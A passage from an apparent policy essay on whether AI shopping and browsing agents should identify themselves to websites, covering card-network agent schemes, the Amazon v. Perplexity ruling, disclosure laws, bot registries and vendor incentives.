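But if the traveller's agent signs its requests as Birch and then presents her PACT token, the token hides her identity while the signature reveals the vendor. PACT can hide the vendor only from sites that don't also require a signature. Cloudflare's division of the work therefore protects people from being identified, but it doesn't stop a hotel from preparing altered content for one company's agents.

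### Paying by card

Card companies have chosen named agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth, as Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain. American Express plans to use it too. A purchase works as follows:

1. The agent's developer registers with Visa or Mastercard, which publishes the agent's public key in its own directory.
2. The agent signs its requests to the shop and includes a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying. It adds a number that it uses only once, so that nobody can replay the request.
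3. Cloudflare, or another company working for the shop, finds the key in the directory and checks the signature, the time, the number and the tag.
4. The shop indicates how it expects payment, for example with a card network's token or through a guest checkout.
5. The card network can link the transaction to the cardholder.

Merchants want to know whether the agent is an approved one, whether it represents a regular customer, and what instructions the customer gave, and a name helps with all three. The name matters most because a card payment can be reversed. When a traveller disputes the charge for a third night, the hotel, the bank and the vendor each have a reason to say someone else should bear the loss. A registered agent at least gives them a signed record of which agent made the purchase.

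This argument is much weaker before anyone pays. In Lohe and Allen's example, the agent already signs while browsing, to show that it is acting for a specific Visa cardholder. The hotel can therefore learn the agent's identity before it quotes a price. Since the schemes distinguish browsing from paying, an agent could search with a hidden credential and sign only when it is ready to pay:

| Stage | What the hotel needs | Could the vendor stay hidden? |
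|---|---|---|
| Searching for a room | A limit on the number of searches | Yes |
| Holding a room without paying | A limit on holds, or a deposit | Yes |
| Paying by card | An approved agent and a cardholder | Not under the Visa and Mastercard schemes |
| Disputing the charge | A record of who ordered what | No, if the vendor holds the record |

Like logging in only to pay, this works only if the hotel shows prices to agents that haven't identified themselves. The hotel would have little reason to do that if most agents were willing to sign.

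Agents may not need to name themselves to make small payments for reading. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August and made identity optional. If an agent pays a fraction of a cent before it receives an article, the publisher has its money and is unlikely to face a dispute. Payment addresses the publishers' complaint more directly than identification does. However, Galilee and colleagues expect each paid visit to leave a receipt that proves which agent fetched which page, and such a receipt would reveal the name again.

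### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over undeclared agents became public in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon objected to the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which shopped in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as an agent. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of those accounts while the case continued.

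On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, so the customer is the person accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

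The decision depended heavily on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages itself. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges relied on a brief from several organisations, including Mozilla, for this description. They also found that an order against Perplexity would harm consumer choice and hold back a new technology, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported.

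The August decision sent the case back to the lower court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court decided who accesses the site under two computer crime laws, so the ruling doesn't establish a right to shop anonymously. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. A shop could presumably use its terms to require agents to identify themselves, and close the accounts of customers whose agents don't. The court's reasoning may not extend to Muse, because Muse runs in the cloud and Meta's servers fetch the page. Becker's paper is about remotely hosted agents like Muse, so it and the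 court's decision mostly concern different products.

### Laws on disclosure

Some laws require bots to disclose what they are. Meunier's glossary lists compliance with transparency rules first among the reasons for agents to identify themselves. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

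Both laws protect people who might mistake a machine for a human. A shopping agent that requests a list of rooms deals with a web server, so neither law clearly applies. If the agent haggled with a receptionist in a chat window, it might have to disclose that it was an AI, but it wouldn't have to name its vendor. An anonymous credential that only agents can hold could carry the same information.

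### Bots that sites would rather keep out

A site that knows a bot's name can block it for being useful to someone else. Rescorla and Barnes list hypothetical examples, such as price comparison and checks for housing discrimination, rather than documented incidents, but sites have a motive to block bots. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* reported that Amazon and Shopify, which together handle more than half of US online shopping, were blocking AI agents to keep control of how customers find products and protect their advertising businesses.

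Whether a bot is considered abusive or a public service also depends on who is judging. Lee calls mass price scrapers evidently malicious, along with programs that test stolen cards. A hotel might say the same of a consumer group's comparison tool. Cloudflare's bot directory includes price scraping in its data collection category, so a comparison service that describes itself honestly might end up in a category that many shops want to block.

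A bot that checks for discrimination faces a worse problem, because to keep its verified status with Cloudflare it must obey each site's instructions to crawlers and must not evade the owner's preferences. A landlord who discriminates can tell it to stay away. The bot then can't do its job unless it hides its identity, which risks its status on every site that relies on Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* softens this requirement a little by asking bots to respect site owners' wishes "where proportionate and technically feasible", but it doesn't specify who decides what is proportionate.

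Defenders of naming can reply that anonymity protects bad visitors as well as good ones. If the hotel can't recognise the consumer group, it can't recognise the rival copying its prices either, and has to rely on limits for both. Investigators can also use volunteers instead of bots, as in the study of Instacart's prices. And a legislature could give approved investigators a right of access under their own names.

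That last remedy has a serious flaw, because a landlord can show a named inspector an honest page. Volunteers avoid this problem but are too slow and expensive to check thousands of sites every week. The reply about rivals is stronger, because a limit of 100 searches a day may suit an investigator who needs 50 and still let a patient competitor copy a small hotel's prices.

### Registries and newcomers

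A name gets an agent access only if sites recognise it, which favours companies that are already well known. In August 2025, Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praised the signatures but criticised Cloudflare's list of trusted bots as centralised and curated. It objected that agents had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and generate enough traffic, and could lose their place if their traffic dropped off. A new agent has little traffic partly because sites don't yet admit it. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the dashboard doesn't show applicants why they were rejected, so they have to contact support.

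Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers for agents, compares a signed identity to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. A company with staff to negotiate those partnerships has an advantage over a hobbyist with an old computer.

Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* answers that its newer directory, BotBase, is meant to record facts about all known bots, including badly behaved ones, not just to approve good ones. An agent that declares itself should face fewer obstacles, and one that abuses the trust loses its verified status. Anonymity doesn't remove the gatekeeper either, since sites still choose which attesters to accept. But the hobbyist has more ways to gain access when an attester can vouch for her instead of her software.

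IETF's *AAuth* (2026), a draft protocol, allows something in between. An agent can sign with a key without proving its identity, or it can present a token that establishes who it is. With the first method, the hobbyist could build a good record at the hotel without registering anywhere. The hotel could link her visits through the key but wouldn't know her name. A fraudster could discard a bad record by making a new key, so the hotel would have to start every unknown key with a small allowance.

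### Which tasks need a name

Search engines have good reasons to identify their crawlers. A crawler makes many requests, no user's privacy is at stake, and the site may need to ask the company to slow it down. Naming also suits agents that make card payments, because a dispute can arise weeks later and someone has to answer for it. It also suits agents that work in an existing account, such as a guest's account with a hotel. The hotel already knows the guest and mainly needs to know whether the agent is hers or a thief's. She gives up some protection against altered content, though, because the hotel also learns the agent's vendor.

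Credentials that hide the vendor suit comparing prices, reading public pages and checking for discrimination. Each visit can do little damage, a limit can contain most of it, and a site that knows who is visiting can defeat the purpose of the visit. Reserving a room without paying falls between these tasks and those for which an agent should name itself. A refundable deposit or a limit of two holds would protect the hotel from most abuse, but a large group booking might justify asking for a name.

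### Why a vendor would give up a name that earns access

Vendors have a strong incentive to identify themselves when sites reward them for it. Cloudflare planned a rule that lets a shop exempt every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard from its other bot defences. Edge Network's *Verified agents*, the documentation for a competing product, goes further. It describes a system that always treats undeclared automation aggressively, and it presents declaring an identity as the fast path.

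The benefits of hiding the vendor's name are harder for customers to see. A traveller whose agent is refused service may switch vendors, but she probably never finds out about an overcharge. A vendor that cares mainly about keeping customers will therefore worry more about refusals than about altered content, even if altered content harms its customers more.

Reputation also gives the better vendors a reason to name themselves. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar send equal numbers of anonymous agents, and 1%, 3% and 8% of their visits, respectively, are abusive. The hotel sees an average of 4% and sets its limits to match. Ash can get better terms by giving its name, and once it does, the average for the remaining anonymous agents rises to 5.5%. Birch then does better by giving its name too. Only Cedar's agents, with their 8% rate, are still unnamed, so the hotel can identify them by their lack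 of a name.

Several things could stop this process. A vendor whose name gets it refused, as Perplexity's might at Amazon, has a reason to stay hidden however well its agents behave. A new vendor gains little by revealing a name nobody knows. Vendors whose models are easy to mislead would protect their customers by hiding their names, though they may not want to admit it. And if the anonymous crowd includes people using ordinary browsers, a visitor without an agent's signature doesn't look suspicious, so the crowd can remain even after Ash and Birch leave it.

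So far, most agents don't identify themselves, despite the rewards for doing so. Almost none of the legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data carried a verified identity. Few of those agents were protecting their users with an anonymous credential either, since no such system for agents is in wide use. Most were unsigned, so sites couldn't reliably tell whose agents they were, and users still had no reliable privacy.
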